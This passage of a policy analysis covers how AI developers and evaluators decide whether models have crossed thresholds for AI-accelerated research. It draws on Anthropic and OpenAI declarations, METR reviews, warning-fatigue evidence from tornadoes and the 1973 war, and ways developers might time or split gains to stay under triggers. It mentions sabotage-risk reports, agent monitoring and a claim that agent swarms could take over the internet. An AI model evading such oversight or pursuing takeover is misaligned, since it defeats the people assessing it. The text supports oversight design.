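Model 2 was well short of the mark, but it scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would take a model past 85%. The mark is a judgement, as the 0.6 was in February. When a model passes it, Anthropic will have to either declare that the threshold has been crossed or explain why the mark was wrong.

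According to Mowshowitz, staff opinions had also changed, and substantial numbers of engineers now said AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months. Under the policy in force until February 24, this would have been directly relevant to the threshold for entry-level work. Anthropic had since dropped that threshold, so the answers could no longer trigger it.

Anthropic was firmer in public than with METR about how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa (2026) compares the two accounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

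Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. No method of measuring research speed can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but an official would have asked what happens next only after reading "roughly two".

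Anthropic did not treat the matter as an emergency because it regards the doubling as a potential early warning. It is most worried about a later stage, in which automated research compounds and produces an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. On the illustrative baseline of 9x a year, a thousandfold scale-up is only about three times the normal pace, so the doubling would not give much warning of it.

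The threshold had also changed a week before the report's cut-off date, when the July wording took effect. That wording is harder to meet than the April one. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. Mowshowitz also expects these companies to act on a model that is obviously risky, even if it is technically below the threshold. If this is right, the written threshold matters less than the judgement of the people applying it.

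Anthropic says that since April 29 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research anyway, as part of a wider investigation of Anthropic.

### The declaration in November

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR doubted Anthropic's verdict this time, whereas in its spring review of the February report it had accepted the verdict but criticised the evidence.

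The public could check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central finding was that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

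Anthropic was already changing its position. That week it wrote in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Ajeya Cotra used METR's findings to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10 it filed an amended prospectus declaring that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is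 heading.

Anthropic's threshold covers a rate of progress that the company observes or expects, so the company can cross it even if every verdict on an individual model is "no". The wording of those verdicts can hide this. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low partly because the model's ability to accelerate research was "in line with current trends". If AI has already sped up the current trend, a model can match it even when progress is far faster than Anthropic would expect without AI.

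If Anthropic crossed the threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to declare it. In Chan and colleagues' central case, the pace of progress rises from double to tenfold in less than eight months, so a similar delay would use up about half of that time. Their case assumes full automation, which Anthropic has not reached. Anthropic may also have been right in its August verdict and crossed the threshold only in the autumn.

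Where Anthropic made the declaration may matter. Under US law, a company can be liable to investors for leaving a material risk out of a prospectus. A safety report exposes it to less liability of this kind, so Anthropic's lawyers may have had more reason to insist on caution in the November prospectus than in the August safety report.

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High level for self-improvement is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework has no "automated research intern" level, but an intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, so on a literal reading OpenAI announced something below High.

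Job titles are a poor guide to the effect on research, though. A company can run thousands of copies of an automated intern at once, at any hour. A researcher with fifty such interns might get more done than one with a single experienced engineer, or might spend the whole day checking the interns' work. An assessor would need to know how much the interns add to what a typical researcher accomplishes.

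OpenAI had been more specific about other dangers. A month before the intern announcement, it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which says that OpenAI's models had approached the High level for biology in June 2025 and that the company had rated earlier models High for cybersecurity. It lists self-improvement among the capabilities the framework covers but gives no level for it. Neither announcement makes clear whether OpenAI has ever declared a model High for self-improvement.

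A company has good reason to publicise an impressive ability but little reason to publicise a negative verdict, which is more likely to appear deep in a system card. Google DeepMind's model cards raise the same issue. An auditor of either company should compare the cards model by model and check whether each gives an explicit verdict on AI research. The reasons for the verdict matter as much as the verdict itself. If one card bases its verdict on low test scores and the next on staff opinion, the tests have probably saturated in between.

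### Two burdens of proof

When evidence is ambiguous, the verdict depends on which side has the burden of proof. The rule can be to declare a crossing only when the evidence shows that it has happened, or to declare one (or at least act as if it has happened) unless the evidence rules it out. OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity in the summer of 2026 shows how much this choice matters.

In July, after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, people disputed whether the models had met the Critical level for cybersecurity. To reach that level, a model must either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

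The argument for rating the models Critical was that they had broken into a real company, which is stronger evidence than success in a simulation. The argument against was that one company is not "many" systems, that Hugging Face might not count as well protected, and that one success does not show a reliable ability. These objections are reasonable, and they are enough to keep a model at High if the rule requires proof that it has crossed the threshold. They would count for much less if the rule required proof of safety, because none of them shows that the models lacked the ability.

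OpenAI applied the second rule to its next model, Astra, which had played no part in the breach. After a few days of test results and expert assessments, it concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability, and said so publicly the next day. It tightened security, paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. It also said government agencies would test the model. OpenAI confirmed on September 3 that Astra had reached Critical, almost four weeks after the extra precautions began.

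If Anthropic had applied the same rule to AI research in August, its private statement that it plausibly exceeded a factor of two would have been enough to declare the threshold crossed. Its policy instead requires the company to determine that it observes or expects a doubling, so the threshold is treated as not crossed if the company is unsure.

METR's central estimate is 2, with a range from 1.3 (about two-thirds of the estimate) to 3 (one and a half times it). If future estimates are proportionally as uncertain, an assessor could no longer rule out a doubling once the central estimate reached about 1.3, because the top of the range would then be 2. An assessor who had to prove a doubling would wait until the central estimate reached about 3.1, when the bottom of the range would be 2.

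With the illustrative baseline of 9x a year, progress at 3.1 times the normal pace is an effective scale-up of about 900x a year. The proof would therefore arrive at about the point where Anthropic's most feared scenario begins. The comparison is rough because METR was tracking capability scores rather than effective scale-up, but better measurement would narrow the gap between the two rules from both sides.

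Anthropic had already tried a compromise. Under its older policy, if a model crossed the threshold, the company had to set out the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it did not want to rely solely on a subjective verdict. Much less then depended on the verdict. This approach works only for safeguards that a company will adopt without being sure it needs them, such as writing a report, and is harder to extend to stopping development.

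Besides the harm from warning on weak evidence, a "cannot rule out" standard can make warnings uninformative. Once models saturate the relevant tests, assessors can rule out very little, so they report "possibly crossed" for every new model and officials learn nothing from the next announcement. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by continuing to test until it could confirm the level. For AI research, neither company has a test that could confirm the level.

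### Signs an auditor can look for

An auditor rarely sees a company decide in bad faith, and may never need to. Every sign in this table can have a harmless explanation, so each is paired with a request that would help the auditor tell whether it does.

| Sign | Possible harmless explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls from one assessment to the next, but the verdict stays the same | The evidence has become noisier without pointing either way | The result that would have changed the verdict, and the date on which the company wrote it down |
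| A model passes a preset score and assessors turn to other evidence | The score was a rough guess | Whether a result below the mark would have counted as proof of "no" |
| Assessors recheck only the answers that suggest a crossing | Those respondents did misread the question | The original answers, including blanks, and a recheck of some of the others |
| The public wording is firmer than the private wording | Details would help competitors | Both versions side by side |
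| The company compares a new model with the current trend | The current trend is easier to measure | A comparison with the fixed baseline |
| The threshold changes shortly before an assessment | The old wording was faulty | A verdict under both wordings |
| Every model is below the threshold, but the company's research is speeding up | The speed-up comes from new chips or staff | A separate verdict on the company's overall pace |

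Falling confidence is the most useful of these because an auditor can follow it in public documents. A company's estimate of the chance that the threshold has been crossed could rise from 5% to 20% to 45% while its verdict stays at "no", and three reports that give only the verdict would look much alike. If the company publishes the percentages, an auditor can easily see the rise. Companies may resist, since readers who see 45% may ask why the company is carrying on as before.

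Alder, the imaginary developer, could settle in advance who bears the burden of proof. In January it would name the tests it relies on and the score at which each counts as saturated. Until most of those tests had saturated, its outside evaluator would declare that the threshold had been crossed only if there was positive evidence. After that, the evaluator would declare a crossing unless Alder could show that it had not happened.

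This encourages Alder to keep its tests fresh, which is useful, but also to fill them with tasks that models fail for irrelevant reasons, such as a badly written instruction or a missing file. The evaluator would therefore have to approve each new test and try its tasks on human researchers first. If the tasks take a person several weeks, these trials could cost more than the rest of the assessment.

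## Deciding how sure to be before warning: false alarms and warning fatigue

An assessor who can neither prove nor rule out a crossing still has to decide whether to warn. The assessor needs a trip point, the probability of a real crossing above which a warning is worth giving. The right trip point depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed crossing would do, and on whether people stop listening after false alarms.

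### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a developer has reached the dangerous level. C_false is the harm done by a false alarm, such as several weeks of needlessly paused research. C_miss is the harm done by a missed alarm, counting only what a timely warning would have prevented.

If the assessor warns, the warning is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_false. If the assessor stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

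p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a warning is justified once the probability of a real problem reaches 1/21, or about 5%. About 19 in 20 warnings given at exactly that probability will be false, but each will still have been the right decision.

The ratio of 20 is an assumption. With a ratio of 5 the trip point is 17%, and with a ratio of 100 it is 1%. People also disagree about the ratio because the two mistakes affect them differently. Alder would bear all the losses from pausing its own research, but most of the harm from a missed alarm would fall on others. With a ratio of 20, if one-twentieth of that harm fell on Alder, both mistakes would hurt it equally, and by the same formula it would not warn until p passed 50%.

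Warnings can be expensive even when people only have to take shelter. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when a warning covered a whole county, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an outside body carries out 20 reviews a year across several developers, and that in 5% of them, or one a year, the developer has reached the dangerous level. The body's test detects 90% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other reviews.

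In an average year the test produces 0.9 correct warnings and 1.9 false alarms (10% of 19), or 2.8 alarms in all. The test is right nine times in ten on both kinds of review, but only about a third of its alarms are real because the base rate of crossings is low. Reviews without a crossing outnumber those with one by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate on them produces more alarms than the real crossings do.

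The body should still warn every time the test raises an alarm. An alarm raises the probability of a crossing from 5% to 32%, above the 5% threshold for warning, and silence lowers it to 0.6%. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, the errors do 3.9 units of harm a year, 1.9 from false alarms and 2 from the one crossing in ten that the test misses. With no warnings at all, the total would be 20.

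### How fatigue moves the trip point

The calculation so far assumes that officials act on every warning. Suppose instead that each false alarm cuts the chance that they act on the next warning by a fifth. Officials who were certain to act on the first warning would then have an 80% chance of acting after one false alarm and 64% after two.

A false alarm now wastes effort worth 1 unit and also removes a fifth of the value of the next correct warning. If another real crossing is on the way and a warning of it would be worth 20 units, that loss is 4 units. C_false then rises from 1 to 5, and the trip point rises from 5% to 5/25, or 20%.

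With fatigue, higher stakes make surprisingly little difference to how sure someone should be before warning. Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should warn at a probability of 0.1% if there is no fatigue, but should wait for about 17% if there is, because higher stakes also make it worse for officials to ignore the next warning. If the current crossing is the last one that matters, there is no reason to preserve credibility, and the original formula applies.

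Fatigue also changes which test the reviewing body should use. The table compares the original test with a more sensitive version and a stricter one. It assumes that officials start the year fully ready to act and that the real crossing comes at the last of the 20 reviews.

| Test | Real crossings caught | Wrongly fires on | False alarms a year | Yearly cost without fatigue | Average readiness at the real crossing | Yearly cost with fatigue |
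|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 98% | 30% | 5.7 | 6.1 | 31% | 19.7 |
| Original | 90% | 10% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 68% | 9.6 |
| Strict | 75% | 3% | 0.6 | 5.6 | 89% | 7.2 |

The original test is best only when there is no fatigue. With fatigue, the strict test is best, although it misses a quarter of real crossings, and the sensitive test is hardly better than having no warnings.

The importance of fatigue depends on how much each false alarm reduces readiness. If the reduction were 2% instead of 20%, the trip point would rise only from 5% to 6.5%, and designers could mostly ignore fatigue.

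### Evidence from tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are useful for studying warning fatigue because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records which ones were false. In the years before 2015, 74% of its tornado warnings were false alarms.

The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. It estimated that, other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

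This evidence is indirect, since casualty records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events and asked what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). A county's actual false-alarm ratio helped predict whether residents took protective action, but not how common they believed false alarms to be. Only 11% of the households called gave an interview, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

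It is hard to see how a high rate of false alarms could wear people down if they don't notice it. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, also found that perceptions in the southeastern United States did not match the actual false alarm ratio, but in their data the actual ratio did not predict behaviour. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods, which Trainor and colleagues review, mostly found that false alarms had no effect.

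Fatigue among the public is therefore probably real in some places, but much weaker than a one-fifth drop in the chance of responding after each false alarm. At that rate, a household that had experienced ten false alarms would have an 11% chance of responding to the next warning, and researchers would detect the effect more easily.

Forecasters have still acted on the evidence by raising their threshold for warning and accepting that they will miss more tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. It isn't clear that this saves lives overall. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, so the weather service could not expect to reduce casualties by trading one for the other.

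Another tornado finding matters more for AI, because useful AI warnings have to come months ahead. Black and Ashley (2011) describe previous research in which warnings given up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while those given earlier were associated with more deaths than no warning. One possible reason is that when no tornado appears, people decide the alarm was false and leave shelter. An official who hears in January that AI research is accelerating, and sees nothing unusual by June, could make the same mistake.

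### The road-salting experiment

Laboratory experiments can vary the false-alarm rate while holding everything else fixed, which field studies cannot do. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full design and numbers.

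The analysis covered 354 psychology students, who each made 60 decisions about whether to salt roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Needless salting wasted $1,000, and a missed freeze cost $4,000 more than salting would have, so the right trip point by the cost rule was 20%. A computer advised most of the students, using different trip points for different groups. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

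| Trip point of the advice | Share of salting advice that was a false alarm | Compliance, advice alone | Compliance, advice with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of a group that received none. Raising the trip point from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability clearly affected compliance and decisions. At the 20% trip point, it cut the expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991. Perfect use of the advice would have cut it to $920.

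The experiment cannot rule out warning fatigue, because the share of false alarms varied only between about half and two-thirds. People might trust a system differently if one alarm in ten were false. In an earlier version of the task, nearly 60% of the salting advice was false, and students followed the advice for an average of three nights before giving up. In another, students who first saw a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

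### Israel's two warnings in 1973

Officials who receive AI warnings will be few and well informed, and they may hear only a handful of warnings in a career. The usual cautionary example for such officials is Israel's failure to foresee the Yom Kippur War.

About 80% of the Israeli army were reservists, so the country's defence depended on at least two days' warning to call them up. In April 1973, Israel's best spy in Cairo reported that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told the government on April 24 that this was very unlikely, according to INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that the army called up some reserves and moved a few units forward anyway, and that no attack came.

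In late September, Jordan's King Hussein told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in person that war was coming. By October 3, Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier. At a meeting that day, the head of intelligence research reminded Meir that his service had been right to judge the risk of war low in May, and he judged it low again. She thanked him for calming her down. Egypt and Syria attacked three days later, and 2,656 Israelis died in the war.

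There are several reasons to doubt the usual lesson that the false alarm in May led Israel to ignore the real one in October.

One doubt is whether May 1973 was an alarm at all. Using records of government and army meetings, *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that they called up the reserves for an Independence Day parade. If so, they had not been through a costly false alarm that could have made them tired of warnings. Their review ended with an instruction to prepare for war at the end of the summer, close to when it began in October.

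Sources also disagree about whether the alarm was false. *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) reports that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had intended to attack in May but postponed because Syria was waiting for Soviet weapons. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* rejects the view that an attack was close. If Sadat did postpone, the mistake was to treat the delay as proof that there had never been any danger.

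Other historians explain the surprise without appealing to warning fatigue. Brookings emphasises a fixed belief, shared by generals and politicians, that the Arab states would not start a war they would lose. Ben-Zvi (1995) argues in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* that the main fault was an outdated view of what the Arab armies could do, since the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had recognised the danger of war on the Syrian front by late September. In terms of the cost rule, Ben-Zvi's account is that Israel's leaders underestimated C_miss more than they underestimated p.

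The false alarm in May clearly raised Zeira's standing. He had kept his nerve, and afterward neither Dayan nor the army's chief of staff would readily challenge him. This effect is different from weariness and could occur after a single false alarm. If Alder warned CAISI and nothing followed, officials might still be willing to act on warnings but give more weight to whichever adviser had dismissed the first one.

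### Public warnings about AI

AI developers have been warning about their own products since at least 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for disinformation, spam and impersonation. It released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

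The table sets that warning beside four later ones.

| Warning | Precaution | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI delayed the full release by nine months | No strong evidence of misuse by the end of the delay |
| Statement by AI scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction (2023) | None specified | Impossible to score, since it named no date or capability |
| Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological weapons (2025) | Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards | Anthropic had made no finding that the model had crossed |
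| OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity (August 2026) | OpenAI tightened security and paused some internal uses | OpenAI confirmed the level in four weeks |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic on swarms of AI agents (September 2026) | Amodei called for slower development | Too early to say |

GPT-2 is the clearest false alarm of the five. The full model has been freely available since November 2019, and the feared flood of abuse has not been traced to it, so the warning probably doesn't look false merely because the precaution worked. OpenAI was right that language models would become good enough to produce convincing disinformation, but wrong about how soon. The false alarm did little harm, because OpenAI had no product to sell at the time and researchers waited only nine months for the full model.

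OpenAI's warning about Astra turned out to be correct. If further tests had cleared the model, the warning would have been a false alarm, and the harm would have been a few weeks of restricted use.

Amodei's warning is unusual because it gives a time frame. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote on September 12 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. That period runs from March to September 2027. Because he was describing a capability, he will not be proved wrong if the internet is still working in October 2027, though many people will probably think he has been.

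Since GPT-2, critics have said that AI companies' warnings are marketing, because telling the public that a product is dangerously powerful also tells customers that it is powerful. The charge is plausible when the company gives up nothing by warning. It is weaker when the company restricts its own product, as OpenAI did with Astra, or asks for rules that would slow its own growth, though a large company might hope that such rules would hurt smaller rivals more. An official cannot determine a company's motive and doesn't need to, since a self-interested warning can be correct. It is more useful to ask what evidence came with the warning and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

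### President Trump's "hoax" posts

Two days after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax. In six social media posts, described in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he compared it to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that limits on AI would please only China. He also attacked Amodei by name, and Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes how personal the dispute had become. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump in a phone call that there was too much alarmism.

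This looks like warning fatigue, but the earlier "false alarms" that Trump cited were not about AI, and the warnings about climate change were not false. Someone who groups a new warning with others he already disbelieves will discount it, however good the warner's own record is. Similarly, in the tornado studies, residents' beliefs about how often alarms were false had little to do with the actual rate. A developer can therefore avoid false alarms for years and still be dismissed by an official who believes it has raised them.

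Trump also asked, to cast suspicion, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But his question weakens the charge of marketing, because a company that only wanted to sell more would not ask for ruinous rules. Share prices slipped that Monday as investors considered the prospect of slower building.

Trump's position softened within weeks. On October 4 he set up an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed robust regulation, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust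 regulations* (2026).

It is unclear why he changed his tone, and he had not accepted the regulation the companies wanted. But a model in which every false alarm permanently removes a fifth of an official's readiness would not predict a partial recovery in two months. Readiness can recover, and it can depend on politics as much as on the record of past warnings.

### Stating the probability

If fatigue is uncertain and raising the trip point means more misses, it makes sense to try to make false alarms less damaging. The method with the best experimental support is to state the probability in the warning. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of ice and the road stays dry, the forecaster has not obviously made a mistake.

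In experiments with a similar game of costs and losses, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that flat recommendations to take precautions were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they conveyed false certainty. Combining a probability with a recommendation gave most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster turned probabilities into recommendations was no substitute for giving the probabilities themselves.

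A bare probability can backfire when it is low. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile above 17%, but at probabilities between 17% and 23%, students who saw the number salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. A chance of one in five apparently seemed too small to bother with. Adding a recommendation removed this disadvantage. AI warnings could easily fall in or below that range, so Alder's notice would need both:

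> We estimate a 15% chance that Alder has reached the dangerous level, up from 3% six months ago. We recommend that CAISI begin its own tests this month, because a needless test would do far less harm than failing to detect that Alder had reached that level.

The comparison with the earlier estimate follows a suggestion by LeClerc, who thought people might take an unlikely event more seriously if they knew how much more likely than usual it was. But "five times as likely" can also frighten people about a risk that is still tiny, so the notice should give both percentages.

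Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of days, but Alder's evaluator has too few reviews to do the same. In the worked example, the evaluator assumed a 5% rate of crossings and so expected one in 20 reviews. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be a 39% chance of seeing no more than one. It could take many years to discover that the estimates were half the true rate. The percentages in an AI warning are therefore informed opinions, and giving a range such as "5% to 30%" would often be more honest than giving a single figure.

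### Explaining a stand-down

The National Weather Service has no established way of telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why, so people draw their own conclusions. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them thought that forecasters were lying. The second group tended to believe that false alarms were more common, though the link was weak.

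An explanation might move people from the second view to the first. None of these studies tested that directly, so the case for stand-downs is weaker than the case for probabilities. But Israel's experience suggests that stand-downs could also help the people who issue warnings. When Egypt's exercise ended in May 1973, much of its artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the Suez Canal. Anyone writing down why the warning was over would have had to explain why that equipment was still there, and might have realized that the danger had only receded.

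In Alder's view, a stand-down should identify the evidence that set off the warning and the later evidence that outweighed it. It should also make clear whether the warning came from misreading the data or whether the model has the ability but progress has not sped up yet. The second case is a reason to keep watching.

Stand-downs take work, and they can reveal research that a company wants to keep secret. They can also come too early. If the relevant tests have saturated, Alder may have no evidence that the danger is absent. Standing down because everyone is tired of the alert would then be a missed alarm that also reassures people. The outside evaluator should decide when to issue a stand-down, because it has less to gain from ending the alert.

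### Starting with cheap precautions

The trip point depends on what people do in response, so a response that does less harm when needless justifies an earlier warning. Suppose a full pause does 1 unit of harm if it is needless and prevents 20 units if the crossing is real. A first response, such as tighter security and extra tests, might do 0.1 units of harm if needless and prevent 5 of those 20. By the cost rule, it is worth taking once the probability that the crossing is real reaches 0.1/5.1, or about 2%. The rest of the pause, which does another 0.9 units of harm if needless and prevents the other 15, can wait until the probability reaches about 6%. If only full pauses cause fatigue, and each needless one does another 4 units of harm by reducing readiness, the rest of the pause can wait until about 25%.

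A small precaution helped Israel in 1973. After King Hussein's warning, Dayan thought war was unlikely but still sent part of an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights. By the time Syria attacked, the whole brigade was there, doubling the number of Israeli tanks. Brookings credits the reinforcements with preventing a defeat on that front. Dayan could send them without believing the warning or calling up the reserves.

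The same episode shows the danger of this approach. On October 5, the chief of staff put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line (Even, 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*), but Israel did not mobilise its reserves until the following morning, a few hours before the attack. Leaders who have taken easy precautions may feel less pressure to take a more disruptive step, particularly if they trust those precautions to hold.

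Alder's plan could deal with this by setting a time limit. When the evaluator's estimate passed 2%, Alder would tighten security and give CAISI access to run tests. After 30 days the evaluator would have to publish a new estimate and either withdraw the warning, extend the tests once, or recommend a pause. The deadline would sometimes force the evaluator to decide without enough evidence. Because a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it would then lean toward a pause, and some of those pauses would be unnecessary.

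## Keeping developers from timing or splitting gains to stay under the trigger

The 30-day limit in Alder's plan starts only when its evaluator has an estimate, and the evaluator depends on Alder for models to test and records to read. Alder loses money if declaring a crossing leads to a pause, and it can delay the declaration without lying. It can test later, release its gains in small steps, divide an ability among several models, keep its best model in-house, reword the threshold, or report whichever measure looks least alarming.

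Nobody has documented a developer deliberately timing or splitting gains to stay under an AI research trigger. The best evidence that companies behave this way comes from mergers and banking, where researchers have many cases to compare.

### Mergers and banks

US companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. In 2001 the main size threshold rose to $50 million. Thomas Wollmann's 2019 paper *Stealth Consolidation* found that enforcement against the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and that mergers between competitors became more common among them. His later paper on dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, found that the authorities usually stepped in when a reportable purchase would have left patients with little local choice, but let similar exempt purchases through. A chain could therefore come to dominate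 a town through a series of small purchases.

Neither paper proves that anyone shrank a deal to get under the limit. Companies may have gone ahead with small mergers that they would once have expected the authorities to block. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart come closer to proof in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023). They found about 40% more deals than expected just below the limits, and these deals tended to have contract terms that left more room for assigning a low value. Even so, if there are 140 deals where 100 were expected, most of the 140 are probably there for ordinary reasons, and an investigator can't tell from the total which ones aren't.

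Banks similarly time their borrowing around reporting dates. Many European banks have had to report their leverage (roughly, how much they hold relative to their own capital) as of the last day of the quarter, while large US banks report averages. Benjamin Munyan's 2015 working paper *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market* found that non-US banks pulled an average of $170 billion, about a tenth of the total, out of one US market for short-term loans at the end of every quarter.

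Behn, Mangiante and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*. The world's most important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, when regulators measure them for a score that determines how much extra capital each bank must hold. The banks with more to gain from a lower score cut back more, which suggests that the usual late-December slowdown doesn't fully explain the dip. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed using averages over the year instead. Averages take more work to report, but a bank would have to keep its activities down through the year to get the same reduction in its score.

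Researchers could detect these habits because they had enough deals and banks to study to see what normal behaviour looked like. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and each releases a few a year, which is too few releases to reveal a suspicious cluster just below an AI threshold. The rules therefore have to work without proof of intent.

### Small steps

Suppose Alder must warn the government when a new model makes its research at least twice as fast as the previous model did. Alder then starts using three new models in turn, each making research 1.3 times as fast as the one before.

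| Model | Speed compared with the previous model | Speed compared with January |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| Second | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| Third | 1.3x | 2.2x |

Alder's research is now 2.2 times as fast as in January, but no warning was due. After ten such models, it would be nearly 14 times as fast, still without a warning. This could happen without Alder planning it, because frequent small releases please customers and are arguably safer than rare large ones.

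A fixed baseline repairs the rule, because if Alder compares every model with January's, the third one crosses the threshold. But every later model does too, so the trigger would need further thresholds, such as 4x and 8x. Cumulative counting avoids this by adding up all gains since the last full review and resetting to zero after the next one. Alder could then exploit the reset by arranging a quick, shallow review at 1.9x, so the outside evaluator has to decide what counts as a full review.

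Either repair will also catch slow progress, given enough time. If each model gains 10% over the last, the eighth crosses 2x, even if that takes four years. A threshold meant to detect acceleration therefore also needs a time limit. Alder's rewritten threshold, for example, is an effective scale-up of 9x over any six months.

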